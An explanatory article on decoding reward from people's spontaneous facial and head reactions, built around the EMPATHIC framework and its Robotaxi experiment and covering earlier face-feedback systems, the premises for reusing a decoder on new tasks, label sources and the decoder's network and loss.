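# Learning reward from human reactions and reusing the decoder on new tasks

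## What it means to decode reward from reactions

Learning from implicit human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or software agent gets better at a task by using the reactions of people watching it. For example, a robot arm sorting rubbish is supposed to put aluminium cans in a recycling bin, but it picks up a cardboard box and drops it in with the cans. The person across the table presses no button and gives no instruction, but she frowns as the arm lifts the box and shakes her head when it lands. Nobody asked her to react, and she may not notice that she has. A camera pointed at her face still records some information about how well the robot is doing, and a model that could turn the recording into a number would give the robot a form of correction that takes her no effort.

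Such a model, called a reaction decoder, takes a recording of a person's reaction and outputs an estimate of reward, or of another number that describes how the task is going. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built one from facial expressions and head movements and tried it on a sorting task like the one above. Decoders are attractive because engineers could train one on a task where they know what every outcome is worth, then reuse it on people watching agents do other tasks, where nobody has specified what counts as success.

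### Rewards and two kinds of feedback

Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error, describes a task as a sequence of steps. At each step the agent finds itself in some state (for the arm, the position of its joints and of the objects on the table), takes an action (a command to its motors) and receives a reward, which is a number. Cui and colleagues set the reward in their sorting task at +2 for a can in the bin, −1 for any other object and 0 the rest of the time. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy. The sum of the rewards over an episode, meaning one run of the task, is the return, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

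$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60 per cent of an immediate one. Many agents also keep a value function, which estimates the return expected from a state or after an action. Reward and value can easily differ. Reaching for a can brings no reward in itself, but it has a high value because the can usually ends up in the bin, which is rewarded.

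A programmer usually writes the reward function in advance. This is awkward for a household robot, because tastes differ and few owners could state theirs as a formula. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) remark in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that defining a valid reward function is often as hard as solving the problem. So a person has to judge the agent's behaviour while it works.

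A person gives explicit feedback to teach the agent, for example by pressing a "good job" button, giving a rating or making a correction. Implicit feedback carries information about the agent's performance without that aim. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as a side-effect of actions that serve other purposes, as when someone sets aside the tool a robot has just handed them. Metz and colleagues separate the intent behind feedback from its form, which this contrast tends to conflate. A grimace at a robot that is cleaning the furniture badly has no intent behind it. A smile put on for the robot's benefit looks much the same to a camera, but it serves the same purpose as a button press. Intent matters for a reaction decoder because people usually make a posed expression larger and clearer than a spontaneous one.

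Kate Candon, who studies human-robot interaction at Yale, gives one reason to learn from unposed reactions in AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025). Her participants played a version of Space Invaders beside a small humanoid robot and could press buttons to tell it how it was doing, but they seldom did because they were busy with the game. People react even when they aren't trying to teach, for example by scowling at robot vacuums or scolding automatic doors. Cui and colleagues expect this implicit feedback to carry less information per minute than explicit feedback, and think it may be harder to interpret.

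### The observer's hidden reward function

The standard formal model of a sequential task is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states $S$, the actions $A$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, a distribution $d_0$ over starting states and the discount factor $\gamma$. Cui and colleagues define learning from implicit human feedback by changing one item and adding two:

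$$\langle S, A, T, R^{\mathcal{H}}, X^{\mathcal{H}}, \Xi, d_0, \gamma \rangle$$

$R^{\mathcal{H}}$ is the reward function of a particular human, the observer. $X^{\mathcal{H}}$ is the set of observations that the agent's sensors might make of the observer, such as a video frame showing a raised eyebrow. The observation function $\Xi$ gives the probability of each observation $x$, given $R^{\mathcal{H}}$ and what the agent has done so far. The agent must maximise the return under $R^{\mathcal{H}}$ without ever receiving any of its values, so it has to infer the reward function by working out which ones would make the observer's reactions likely.

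The set-up resembles a partially observable Markov decision process, the usual model for an agent that cannot see the full state, like a card player who cannot see the other hands, except that here the agent does not know the goal. Two other details of the definition cause problems later. First, observations are not synchronized with the agent's steps, so a video frame is not labeled with the step it belongs to. Second, Cui and colleagues treat the reward function $R^{\mathcal{H}}$ as fixed, but they let the observer's reaction also depend on the observer's understanding of the task and expectations of the agent, both of which change as the observer watches. The same mistake can therefore draw a wince the first time and no reaction the fifth. They acknowledge that their decoder does not account for these changing expectations.

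### Two stages

Nobody knows $\Xi$, and the theory of facial expression is unsettled. A smile, for example, may mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. EMPATHIC therefore uses data instead of trying to derive $\Xi$ from theory.

In the first stage, the experimenters choose a training task whose reward function $R$ they know and give the observers a reason to care about it, so that $R^{\mathcal{H}}$ aligns with $R$. They film the observers watching an agent that deliberately performs the task imperfectly. A program uses $R$ to calculate the reward at every step, or some other task statistic (any number computed from the reward, such as the value of an action). These numbers label the matching stretches of video, and a neural network learns to predict the labels from the video. Cui and colleagues used a simulated taxi game in which the taxi's earnings determined the observers'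 pay.

The second stage moves to a deployment task, where the agent has little or no reward of its own. A person watches the agent, and the decoder turns that person's reactions into estimates. The agent uses these to adjust its policy, decide what to explore, or infer $R^{\mathcal{H}}$ and plan with it. Cui and colleagues leave the choice of signal open, with faces as one option. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) takes a similar approach with EEG, the electrical activity recorded at the scalp. For each of twelve participants, a decoder trained on the other eleven estimated the probability that a robot's action would evoke an error-related potential, a brief change in EEG after a person sees or makes an error. The learning robot's reward function included that probability.

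EMPATHIC's decoder receives only the human's reaction, not the agent's state or action, for two good reasons. First, a map of taxis and roadblocks has no counterpart on a sorting table, so a network that needed the map could not be used outside the taxi game. Second, the state and action already determine the reward exactly in the training task. A network that received them along with the face could get a perfect score by looking up the reward of each event and ignoring the face, and it would then be useless wherever the rewards were unknown.

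A decoder that receives only a person's face can misread a reaction because it cannot see what caused it. Candon shows this with a video clip of a woman playing Space Invaders with an artificial partner. She suddenly looks confused and upset because an alien has hit her spaceship. She has lost a life for the first time and does not understand where her ship has gone. Someone who saw only her face would conclude that the partner had blundered, while a viewer who could also see the game would discount the expression at once.

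*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) gives a precise condition for when it is safe to ignore the situation, though for a simpler problem. In that problem, an agent takes a single action and then receives a feedback signal, such as a gesture or an EEG recording, instead of a reward. The central assumption is that the signal depends on the situation and the action only through the reward, so once the reward is fixed, nothing else about the event affects how likely each reaction is.

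The assumption does a lot of work. Let the reward be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $V(\pi)$ be the true success rate of a policy $\pi$. Write $p_1$ for the decoder's average output after a success and $p_0$ for its average output after a failure. The average decoded reward of the policy is then $V(\pi)p_1 + (1 - V(\pi))p_0$, and the difference in decoded reward between two policies comes to

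$$\big(V(\pi) - V(\pi')\big)\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

As long as $p_1$ exceeds $p_0$, the better policy gets the higher score, however poor the decoder is on any single reaction. Suppose a weak decoder outputs 0.60 on average after successes and 0.45 after failures. A policy that succeeds 80 per cent of the time then scores 0.57, and one that succeeds 40 per cent of the time scores 0.51. The gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.06 but keeps the right sign. The decoder's errors don't change the ranking because they affect all policies in the same way, which is true only because the reaction depends on nothing but the reward.

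Xie and colleagues use this result to learn a decoder without any labelled training task. They must also assume that random actions mostly fail, since otherwise the agent might mistake pleasure for displeasure. The known rewards in EMPATHIC's first stage prevent this reversal, but they don't guarantee that the reaction depends only on the reward. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, consider assumptions of this sort often too restrictive for practical use, because different users express the same verdict in different ways and one user may react differently as a conversation moves on. They let the feedback depend on the context and the final state as well as on the reward, and their decoder takes the context and final state as inputs. This is more realistic, but it gives up the independence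 from context and state that lets a decoder move to a task with unfamiliar states.

### Three earlier designs

Three designs before EMPATHIC also tried to train an agent from human facial reactions. They differ from EMPATHIC, and from one another, in what the experimenters told the observer and what the model received as input.

*Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) tested a simulated gripper that had to choose the right grip for each object. A single well-trained user was told to show pleasure or displeasure through simple, repeatable expressions and to press a button whenever the agent misbehaved. Each press gave a reward of −5 and returned the gripper to its starting point. The agent's input was the position of 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth plus a constant, with no information about grip or object. From this it learned a value function that predicted future penalties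 from the user's expression. It then cycled through the grips until the user's face showed approval. When every episode brought a new object, the user pressed the button about 137 times over 15 episodes, compared with 624 for an agent that received the grip and object but not the face. The agent without the face did better when there were only two grips to choose from.

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) had a small robot car find its way through a maze while a camera watched the observer's face. They built on TAMER, a method in which a person rewards an agent by hand, usually with buttons, and the agent learns to predict that feedback for each state and action. An existing network sorted the images of the face into eight categories. A fixed table, made without data from the task, then scored "happy" as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness as −1. The agent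 combined this feedback with ordinary rewards from the maze. Arakawa and colleagues do not report what they told the observer, though Cui and colleagues count the experiment among those that asked people to teach with their faces.

The largest of the three took place at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 used TAMER to train a character in a Super Mario game by pressing keys for good and bad. *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioglu and colleagues, 2016) gave a first account of it, and *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) gave the full one. The experimenters told some visitors that their facial expressions would also count, but only the keypresses had any effect. Afterwards, a neural network learned to tell whether each keypress had been positive or negative from a two-second clip of the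 face centred on that press, without any information about the game.

Cui and colleagues describe their system as, to their knowledge, the first attempt to learn from people who were not told to teach or to react. That claim needs a small qualification, because 244 of the 498 visitors whose data Li and colleagues kept were in groups that were told nothing about facial expressions. These visitors were teaching through keypresses, but their expressions were spontaneous. Without competition between trainers, the network classified 66 per cent of keypresses correctly for visitors who did not know the camera's supposed purpose and 70 per cent for those who thought their expressions counted. When visitors could see one another's scores, the figures were 73 and 78 per cent. Posed expressions are easier to decode, so results obtained from them will overstate how well a decoder works on unposed ones.

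A more basic difference is where the labels come from. Li and colleagues' network learned to predict a trainer's keypresses, which also marked when to look for a reaction. Veeriah and colleagues' value function depended on button presses too. EMPATHIC takes its labels from the task's rewards, so nobody has to press anything in either stage, but the decoder has to work on continuous video in which most moments have no event to react to.

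### The argument for reusable decoders

Cui and colleagues do not lay out their case as a formal argument, but their design relies on seven premises.

1. The observer wants what the training task rewards. The labels come from $R$ and the reactions from $R^{\mathcal{H}}$, so wherever the two part company the decoder learns from wrong labels. The museum visitors supply an example. After a while many of them tired of making Mario run to the right, which is what scores points, and began to teach him other things, such as picking up mushrooms, which score nothing. A decoder trained on the game's official score would have filed their satisfaction under failure.

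2. Reactions carry information about reward that a model can decode. There is decent evidence for part of this. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) cites studies in which people produced more glances, facial expressions, remarks and movements when a robot made an error, and in which the severity of the error affected the response. That supports a decoder that detects mistakes. It is weaker support for one that has to tell a success from a failure, or a small loss from a large one.

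3. One can tie a reaction to its cause. People react late, and sometimes early, when they see a mistake coming. They also react to things that have nothing to do with the agent, as the woman with the lost spaceship did. In simulated mazes, Arakawa and colleagues found that simply adding a person's feedback to the agent's reward sped up learning when the feedback was immediate, and that most of the benefit vanished when it arrived a step or two late.

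4. What the reaction tracks is reward, or something convertible to reward. A face might instead register surprise, in which case an unexpected triumph and an unexpected disaster could look much alike. Or it might register how an outcome compares with what the observer had come to expect. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) cites findings that reactions to a robot shift over the course of an interaction and that repeated errors change the signals people give. If the tenth dropped box costs as much as the first but draws a different face, then the face is tracking something besides the cost.

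5. A noisy decoder is good enough to learn from. The algebra above shows how this can be true, but noise has to be paid for in data. In the guarantee that Xie and colleagues prove, the possible shortfall of the learned policy grows in inverse proportion to $p_1 - p_0$, so halving that gap means roughly four times as many observations for the same assurance. Practical results vary. The robot car learned its maze although about 15 per cent of the readings had the wrong sign, with the maze's own rewards to help it. Li and colleagues replayed their recorded sessions with decoded faces in place of keypresses, and found the Mario agent only slightly better off than with random feedback in the three groups where accuracy was 73 per cent or lower. At 78 per cent it scored about 10 points, against about 20 with the sign of every keypress correct.

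6. The link between reaction and reward holds on other tasks. The first five premises would allow an agent to learn the training task itself from the people who supplied the data, which is of limited use, since the reward there is known already. Reuse requires that $p_1$ still exceed $p_0$ when the task changes. Suppose that the deployment task is one where failures are funny, and the observers laugh at them. A decoder that has learned to associate laughter with gains will then rank the policies in reverse order, and further data will only make it more certain of the wrong answer.

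7. The link holds for other people. Candon observes that responses differ from person to person and from culture to culture, which makes it hard to say which facial reaction means good and which means bad. Cui and colleagues make a more hopeful guess: a single decoder will be generally useful, and one trained for a specific user will be better still. They add that personal training may also protect people whom the original data represent poorly. Their framework accommodates either choice, so this premise can fail in part, with a decoder that works for most observers and misjudges the rest.

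## The training task: pairing reactions with known rewards

In its first stage, EMPATHIC labels each reaction with the reward recorded in the game's log. If the log shows a crash worth −5, the video from around that moment gets the label −5, regardless of the observer's expression.

These labels take almost no effort to produce, and they don't depend on a judge's opinion of what a frown means. They are correct only if premise 1 holds and the observer wants what the game rewards, so Cui and colleagues tied the observer's pay to the agent's score.

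### Robotaxi

The training task, Robotaxi, is a driving game on an 8-by-8 grid. A program steers a yellow bus, which at each step can keep its direction, turn left or turn right. Picking up a passenger earns +6, hitting a roadblock −1 and hitting a parked car −5. All other steps earn 0. The map starts with two objects of each kind. An object disappears when the bus drives onto it, and two steps later another of the same kind appears on a random free square. An episode lasts 200 steps.

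Seventeen people, mostly computer science students with an average age of 20, each watched three episodes in an isolated room. Each began with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 per episode to lease a vehicle. The leases used up the $12, so what the observers took home depended on how the agents performed. They gained $6 for every passenger and lost $1 for every roadblock and $5 for every parked car. The experimenters added or removed chips after each episode, and the observers exchanged their chips for a gift card at the end. Cui and colleagues used chips because they thought tangible gains and losses would bring out stronger reactions.

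Before watching, the observers drove the vehicle themselves for one session that did not count towards their pay. This practice made their reactions less likely to change as they learned the rules, for example from puzzlement at the first roadblock to annoyance at the fifth. The observers also chose which vehicle to lease. The choice affected only the vehicle's appearance, but people may care more about an agent they have picked. Cui and colleagues admit that this reasoning is speculative.

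The experimenters told the observers that a camera was recording their reactions for research, but didn't mention until after the session that an agent might learn from those reactions. The observers therefore had no reason to use their facial expressions to teach. But they knew about the camera, so some may have muted or exaggerated their reactions.

The decoder could learn how people look after a crash only if the bus sometimes crashed, so the program switched between three policies. One was good for the true rewards, heading for passengers and avoiding the other objects. The other two were good for false rewards, which gave the +6 to roadblocks in one case and to parked cars in the other. The program picked one of the three at random at the start and after every pickup or collision. At each step in between, it picked again with probability 0.1. About a third of these picks repeated the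 current policy, so the bus changed policy mid-course about once every 15 steps.

Cui and colleagues included these changes because they suspected that people react more when an agent breaks their expectations. Observers who watch a bus head steadily for a passenger have reason to wince when it veers towards a parked car, whereas they would have no expectations of a bus that turned at random. The changes probably produced stronger reactions, but they also made many of the bad events surprising, and the log doesn't label surprise.

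### What six people could read from the faces

Before relying on a neural network, Cui and five co-authors did the decoder's task themselves. Each watched one shortened episode from each of the 17 observers, with the observer's face next to a disguised version of the game. Coloured squares hid what the objects were, and the background took the colour of the object the bus had last hit. After each episode, they ranked the three colours by reward.

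They scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings. Three objects form three pairs. If a ranking puts $C$ of the pairs in the right order and $D$ in the wrong order, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{3}$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and random guesses average 0. The share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

The six people averaged 0.209, or about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order, where guessing would give 50 (p = 0.078). The best averaged 0.569, or 40 of 51 pairs (p = 0.004), and the others ranged from −0.176 to 0.294. Because one person in six might do well by luck, Cui and colleagues lowered the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.0083, and only the best result met it.

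That result is decent evidence that the reactions contain information about reward. The bus pursued all three kinds of object equally often, so viewers could not infer an object's value from how often the bus pursued it. The result also gives some indirect support to premise 1. If the observers had not cared about the score, or cared in no consistent direction, nobody could have recovered the rewards from their faces.

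It is unclear how much information the reactions carry. The viewers had designed the experiment, so they were hardly typical readers of faces, and five of the six could not reliably do the task. Each ranking also drew on a whole series of events, so a single reaction carries less information than the scores might suggest. A viewer who always recognised the passenger but tossed a coin between the roadblock and the parked car would score 1 half of the time and 1/3 the other half, for an average of 0.667. The best real viewer scored less than that. The test therefore gives no evidence that viewers can tell a $1 loss from a $5 loss by looking at a face, only that they can sometimes tell a loss from a gain.

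Some observers may have shown very little. When Cui and colleagues later ran their trained network on the same episodes, it mostly did badly on the observers whom the human viewers had also found difficult. *Escalating frustration* (Eben, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case among people who were playing for money themselves. Its 32 participants could win 2 euros by completing a series of quick responses, but the computer sometimes blocked them along the way. Electrodes over the muscles used in smiling and frowning showed no difference between wins and blocked attempts, although the participants later reported frustration, especially when blocked close to the reward. People can therefore care about an outcome without showing it on their faces, though earlier experiments with such electrodes did find more frowning after losses.

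### Seven gestures and the meaning of a smile

Cui and colleagues listed seven gestures that had helped them in the test: smiling, pouting, raising the eyebrows, frowning with the eyebrows, nodding, shaking the head and rolling the eyes. Two of the researchers then marked the frames in the recordings where each gesture began and ended, and whether it looked positive, negative or neutral. They could not see the game, so knowledge of a crash could not influence how they read the face. The team did not train the annotators or check how well the two agreed, because it wanted the annotations as an aid to modelling, not as a true record of what observers felt.

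Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones, typically after about a second and a half. The patterns of gestures after −1 and −5 events were very similar, which fits the difficulty of telling small losses from large ones.

Smiles made up a large part of all the gestures, but they had no strong connection with good or bad events. This is a problem for several earlier systems. Arakawa and colleagues' robot car, for example, used a fixed table that counted a happy face as +1. With Robotaxi's observers, that table would have rewarded the bus for many of its crashes. Cui and colleagues accept that the finding might be specific to their game, though it agrees with older research in which people smiled from frustration as well as delight.

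Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration* (2016) reports that participants smiled and nodded when a robot behaved correctly, and frowned and looked away when it made mistakes. But some participants' reactions made the two cases harder to tell apart, and some participants were far more expressive than others. Smiles may well track reward in one task but not in another, so what a decoder learns about them may not transfer.

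### Observers who want something else

Cui and colleagues did not measure whether the payment made observers want the agent to score well. In a comparison of datasets in *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) point out that EMPATHIC's recordings include no observer ratings of the agent. The match between observers' wishes and the score is therefore an assumption, though a reasonable one, which raises the question of what happens to the labels when it fails.

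If an observer earns the same whatever the agent does and is bored, her face looks much the same after a pickup as after a crash, so the labels attach +6 and −5 to nearly identical expressions. But people with nothing to gain may still react. In *When decisions of others matter to me*, Marco-Pallarés, Krämer and colleagues (2010) sat people side by side in pairs, where one gambled 5 or 25 cents at a time and the other watched. The results had no consequences for 16 of the watchers. Another 16 won and lost along with the gambler, and 16 more lost when the gambler won and won when the gambler lost. The researchers used EEG to record the feedback-related negativity, a dip in voltage that usually appears between 250 and 400 milliseconds after bad news.

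Observers with no stake showed this response to the gambler's losses, much as the gamblers did, and the size of the bet made no detectable difference. Observers who shared the gambler's wins and losses responded clearly to outcomes of 25 cents but not to outcomes of 5 cents. If facial reactions follow the same pattern as this brain response, an unpaid observer could still provide labels with the right sign, while payment would help distinguish small rewards from large ones. However, the groups were small, and people may not feel the sympathy for a yellow bus that they feel for a person sitting next to them.

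There is some evidence that having a stake also matters when people watch machines. Musco, Sacheli and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents*, had 24 people take turns playing notes with a partner who played the wrong note half of the time. Participants lost points for these errors in some blocks but not in others. Sharing a goal strengthened their error monitoring whether they believed the partner was a person or a computer. Cui and colleagues suspected that not paying participants hurt their results in a later online trial with friends.

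Suppose an observer finds crashes funny and laughs when the bus hits a parked car, but would still rather have her $5. She wants what the game rewards, so the label −5 is correct. The decoder only has to learn that laughter can accompany a loss, and if other observers smile at gains, it will learn to give smiles little weight. Now suppose she enjoys the crash so much that it is worth $5 to her. Then her smile expresses real approval, and the label is wrong.

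The two observers might look the same on camera. *Schadenfreude*, an article on malicious joy in social media, cites recordings in which the same facial muscles were active during ordinary joy and during pleasure at someone else's misfortune. The activity was stronger for the misfortune, even though participants said they felt more pleasure in ordinary joy. Video therefore doesn't reliably show why someone is smiling. Payment helps because fewer people will sincerely hope for an accident that costs them $5 than for one that costs them nothing.

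An observer who dislikes the task's goal does more damage. She might want a robot to fail, for example, because she expects it to take her job. The watchers in Marco-Pallarés and colleagues' experiment who lost money whenever the gambler won were in much the same position, and their response to bad news followed the gambler's wins. Czeszumski, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Situation Affects How We Process Feedback About Our Actions*, had 26 pairs of people alternate between cooperating and competing for money. When one person was right and the other wrong, neither person's pay changed in a cooperative block, but in a competitive block one won and the other lost. In both kinds of block, the response was stronger for losses than for wins.

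These experiments support Cui and colleagues' decision to use money, since they suggest that a payment rule can largely determine which outcomes people take as bad news. Sympathy may sometimes override the rule. Marco-Pallarés and colleagues describe an earlier study in which women, but not men, showed the response when they profited from a partner's loss, although their own experiment did not reproduce this.

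Indifferent and hostile observers affect a decoder to different degrees. Take some feature of the face, such as how far the eyebrows are lowered, and let $g$ be the difference in its average level between bad and good events among observers who share the game's goal. Suppose that a share $a$ of the observers are like this, a share $v$ react in exactly the opposite way, and the rest react in the same way to everything. The average difference across the whole group is then

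$$(a - v)\,g$$

If 3 of 17 observers are indifferent, the difference falls to 14/17 of its full size, or 82 per cent. If those 3 are hostile instead, it falls to 11/17, or 65 per cent. The difference disappears when hostile observers equal aligned ones in number, and reverses when they outnumber them, so the decoder learns to treat displeasure as a sign of success. A training set can therefore include a few hostile observers among many, but a decoder trained only on one hostile person would learn the reversed relationship.

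### Getting labels in other ways

Several later projects also take their labels from events, but without tying anyone's pay to the outcome. *Why the face?* (2025) recorded people watching 30 videos, ten showing a human failure, ten a robot failure and ten neither, and used the type of video as the label. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) labelled two-second stretches of EEG according to whether the robot had made an error in that trial. The simpler scheme in *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) counted every video frame after a robot's first mistake as an error frame, even if the person had calmed down by then. Because these labels record only that something went wrong, a viewer who did not notice or mind gets the same label as one who was appalled.

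One such dataset has proved very hard to decode. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which researchers had to tell from webcam recordings whether a person was watching a video of a failure or an uneventful one. The organisers' network had a balanced accuracy of 0.504 on people who were not in its training data, where guessing gives 0.5. Part of the reason may be that the viewers had no stake in what they watched, but the lighting and camera angles also varied widely, and only 6 of the 46 videos were uneventful. The three teams that submitted valid models beat the organisers' networks in at least one part of the competition.

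The label can also come from the observer. In a second dataset from the same competition, 29 people watched videos that stopped before the outcome and said whether they expected things to end well or badly. The label was their own prediction, so it could not conflict with what they believed. Even so, the organisers' network scored a clip of someone expecting a bad outcome above a clip of someone expecting a good one only about 56 per cent of the time. The clips were about two seconds long, which leaves little time for a visible reaction. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) applies a similar principle to conversation. A social robot made scripted mistakes, such as interrupting or giving irrelevant answers, and the users' own feedback determined whether each mistake counted as a miscommunication.

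Labels from observers are essential when the task has no correct score. *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026) describes an experiment in which 194 people played Space Invaders with two versions of an artificial partner for a flat payment of $3.60. One version helped early in the game, and the other finished its own side before helping. Sixty per cent of players preferred the late helper, 26 per cent preferred the early one and the rest had no preference. Any reward function that fixed in advance which behaviour was better would have mislabelled the preferences of a large share of the players. For three of the four types of model that Candon tried, adding data on faces and head movements to the players' survey answers made it easier to predict their preferences. However, a preference stated at the end of a session gives little information about which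 moment caused which expression.

Observers can provide finer labels by annotating recordings of themselves. In *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues had 40 people pose for a robot photographer that told jokes, changed its position and sometimes turned away from them. The participants then watched the video and rated each of the robot's actions from 1 to 7 for photography skill, social appropriateness and entertainment value. The summed action ratings for each photo correlated between 0.63 and 0.68 with the participants' separate ratings of the whole photo, so the two sets of ratings were fairly consistent.

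This method captures differences that a single score would hide, such as when a joke is entertaining but does nothing for the photograph. But participants needed nearly 12 minutes on average to annotate 24 actions, and they found it harder to remember what had happened when they annotated after three photos instead of one. Because the experimenters demonstrated the annotation tool at the start, participants also knew they would be judging the robot, which may have affected how they reacted to it.

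Better labels did not make the faces much easier to read. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on participants' reactions and the type of action the robot had taken. Its predictions of photographic skill ratings were off by 1.16 points on average, significantly better than always guessing the average rating, but its predictions for social appropriateness and entertainment were not significantly better than that baseline. Some of the difficulty therefore lies in the reactions and would remain even if every label matched the observer's opinion. For a task like Robotaxi, where the log already supplies the labels, self-annotation could serve as a check on premise 1. Observers could rate a sample of events from their own sessions, and experimenters could then identify observers whose ratings conflicted with the score before training a decoder on their faces.

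## How a decoder turns a recorded face into reward probabilities

Premise 2 is that reactions carry information about reward and that a model can decode it. One of the six people who watched the Robotaxi recordings could rank the game's objects reliably, which supports the first part. To find out whether a program could do it too, Cui and colleagues built a decoder. It uses existing software to measure the face and head in each video frame. A small neural network then turns the measurements from a series of frames into three probabilities, one each for the rewards −5, −1 and +6.

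The network has no output for a reward of 0, so it cannot indicate that nothing has happened. In the Robotaxi test, the times of pickups and collisions come from the game's log, and the network only estimates which kind of event occurred.

### Measuring the face and head

The camera records 30 frames a second. For each frame, the OpenFace 2.0 toolkit estimates which facial action units are active. An action unit is a single visible muscle movement, such as raising the inner brow or pulling up the corners of the lips, defined in a standard coding system. OpenFace gives a yes-or-no reading for 18 units and an intensity for 17 of them, which makes 35 numbers in all. It also estimates the head's position along three axes and its rotation around them.

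The head readings depend on where the camera stands and how the person sits, so Cui and colleagues subtract a running average from each new frame, leaving only departures from the person's recent posture. A lowered chin in a single frame may belong to a nod or to a glance at the poker chips, but nods and head shakes have a rhythm that shows up over many frames. The program therefore applies a Fourier transform to the last 50 frames, about 1.7 seconds at 30 frames a second. This breaks the movement down into regular oscillations, spaced 0.6 cycles per second apart, and gives the strength of each. Nodding twice a second produces high values near 2 cycles per second in the up-and-down rotation, while shaking the head produces high values in the left-and-right rotation.

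The program then merges each run of consecutive frames into one aggregated frame by max pooling, which keeps the highest value of each measurement. Suppose the intensity of a lowered brow is measured as 0, 0, 3, 2 and 0 over five frames. Max pooling records 3, while an average would record 1. Keeping the highest value preserves brief expressions, and many spontaneous ones last less than half a second. But an aggregated frame doesn't show how long a frown lasted, and one misreading by OpenFace can count as much as a real frown.

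### The network

The network's input is a window of 13 aggregated frames, made up of the labeled frame and the 12 after it. Each frame contains 35 action-unit readings and 54 numbers for head motion, for a total of 455 numbers about the face and 702 about the head. One linear layer compresses the face numbers to 64, and another compresses the head numbers to 32. Together, these two layers use less than half as many weights as a single layer that compressed all the numbers to 96. The network joins the results and passes them through four hidden layers, of 128, 128, 64 and 8 units, to the three outputs.

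The network is small by current standards, but it has about 90,000 weights. The final training set contained one and a half episodes from each of 17 people, or about 5,100 steps of the game, and only the steps with a pickup or collision provided a reward label. A network with so many weights and so few examples can memorise the clips it trains on. To prevent this, Cui and colleagues used heavy dropout, which switches off about 63 per cent of the hidden units at random at each training step. The network then cannot rely on a few units that recognise one particular clip.

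### What the loss rewards and penalises

Training adjusts the weights, written $\theta$, to reduce a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,y\cdot\log\operatorname{softmax}(z)\;-\;\lambda_1\,y_{bin}\cdot\log\operatorname{softmax}(z_{bin})\;+\;\lambda_2\,\lVert a-o\rVert_2$$

$z$ stands for the network's three raw outputs, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to 1. The label $y$ is 1 for the true reward and 0 for the other two. The three-way term at the start is therefore minus the logarithm of the network's probability for the true reward. It is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5 and 2.3 if it is 0.1.

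A three-way classification treats the rewards −5, −1 and +6 as unrelated categories rather than numbers, so the loss is the same whether the network mistakes a parked car for a roadblock or for a passenger. The term with $\lambda_1$ corrects this by combining the two negative rewards into one class and scoring the network on good versus bad. Suppose the bus has hit a parked car and the network gives −5 a probability of 0.5. If it gives 0.4 to −1 and 0.1 to +6, the total probability of a bad event is 0.9, but if those two values are swapped, the total is only 0.6. The three-way loss is 0.69 in both cases. With $\lambda_1 = 2$, the value that worked best, the combined loss is about 0.90 in the first case and 1.71 in the second.

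This term suits a small dataset because every collision, large or small, serves as an example of a bad event. It also doesn't require the decoder to distinguish −1 from −5, which helps because observers' gestures looked much the same after both.

The last term uses the gestures that two of the researchers had marked in the recordings. Besides the reward, the network has to predict ten yes-or-no marks for each of the 13 aggregated frames. The marks are written $a$, and the network's prediction of them is $o$. Each window therefore has 130 annotations in addition to its single reward label. The annotations push the shared layers to represent nods and frowns, which people had already found useful, instead of accidental features of the training clips. Cui and colleagues' first working decoder had used the annotations as its only labels. Marking the gestures takes a lot of human work, but it is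 only needed for training, and the trained network takes only the video as input.

### The result on held-out episodes

Each observer had watched three episodes. Cui and colleagues set one aside at random for the final test and used the other two to choose settings such as the learning rate, dropout and layer widths. They compared random combinations of these settings on 17 splits of the data, each of which held out one episode from a different observer. They also held out half an episode from every observer to decide when to stop training, before the network began to memorise the data. For the final test, they trained a single network on all 17 observers, again holding out half an episode from each to decide when to stop.

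The test was the one that the human viewers had taken, ranking the three objects by reward. Three objects can have six rankings, and the program starts by treating all six as equally likely. Write $m$ for a ranking, $q$ for an event and $x$ for the reaction to it. Then

$$P(m \mid q, x) \propto P(q \mid x, m)\,P(m)$$

If a ranking gives +6 to the object that the bus has just hit, the program multiplies that ranking's score by the network's probability for +6. It does this for every event and chooses the ranking with the highest score. Weak evidence can add up. If each event favours the true ranking over a rival by a factor of only 1.2, 20 events favour it by about 38 to 1. But the multiplication treats the events as independent evidence, and if an observer laughs at every crash, the network's probabilities will be wrong in the same direction each time.

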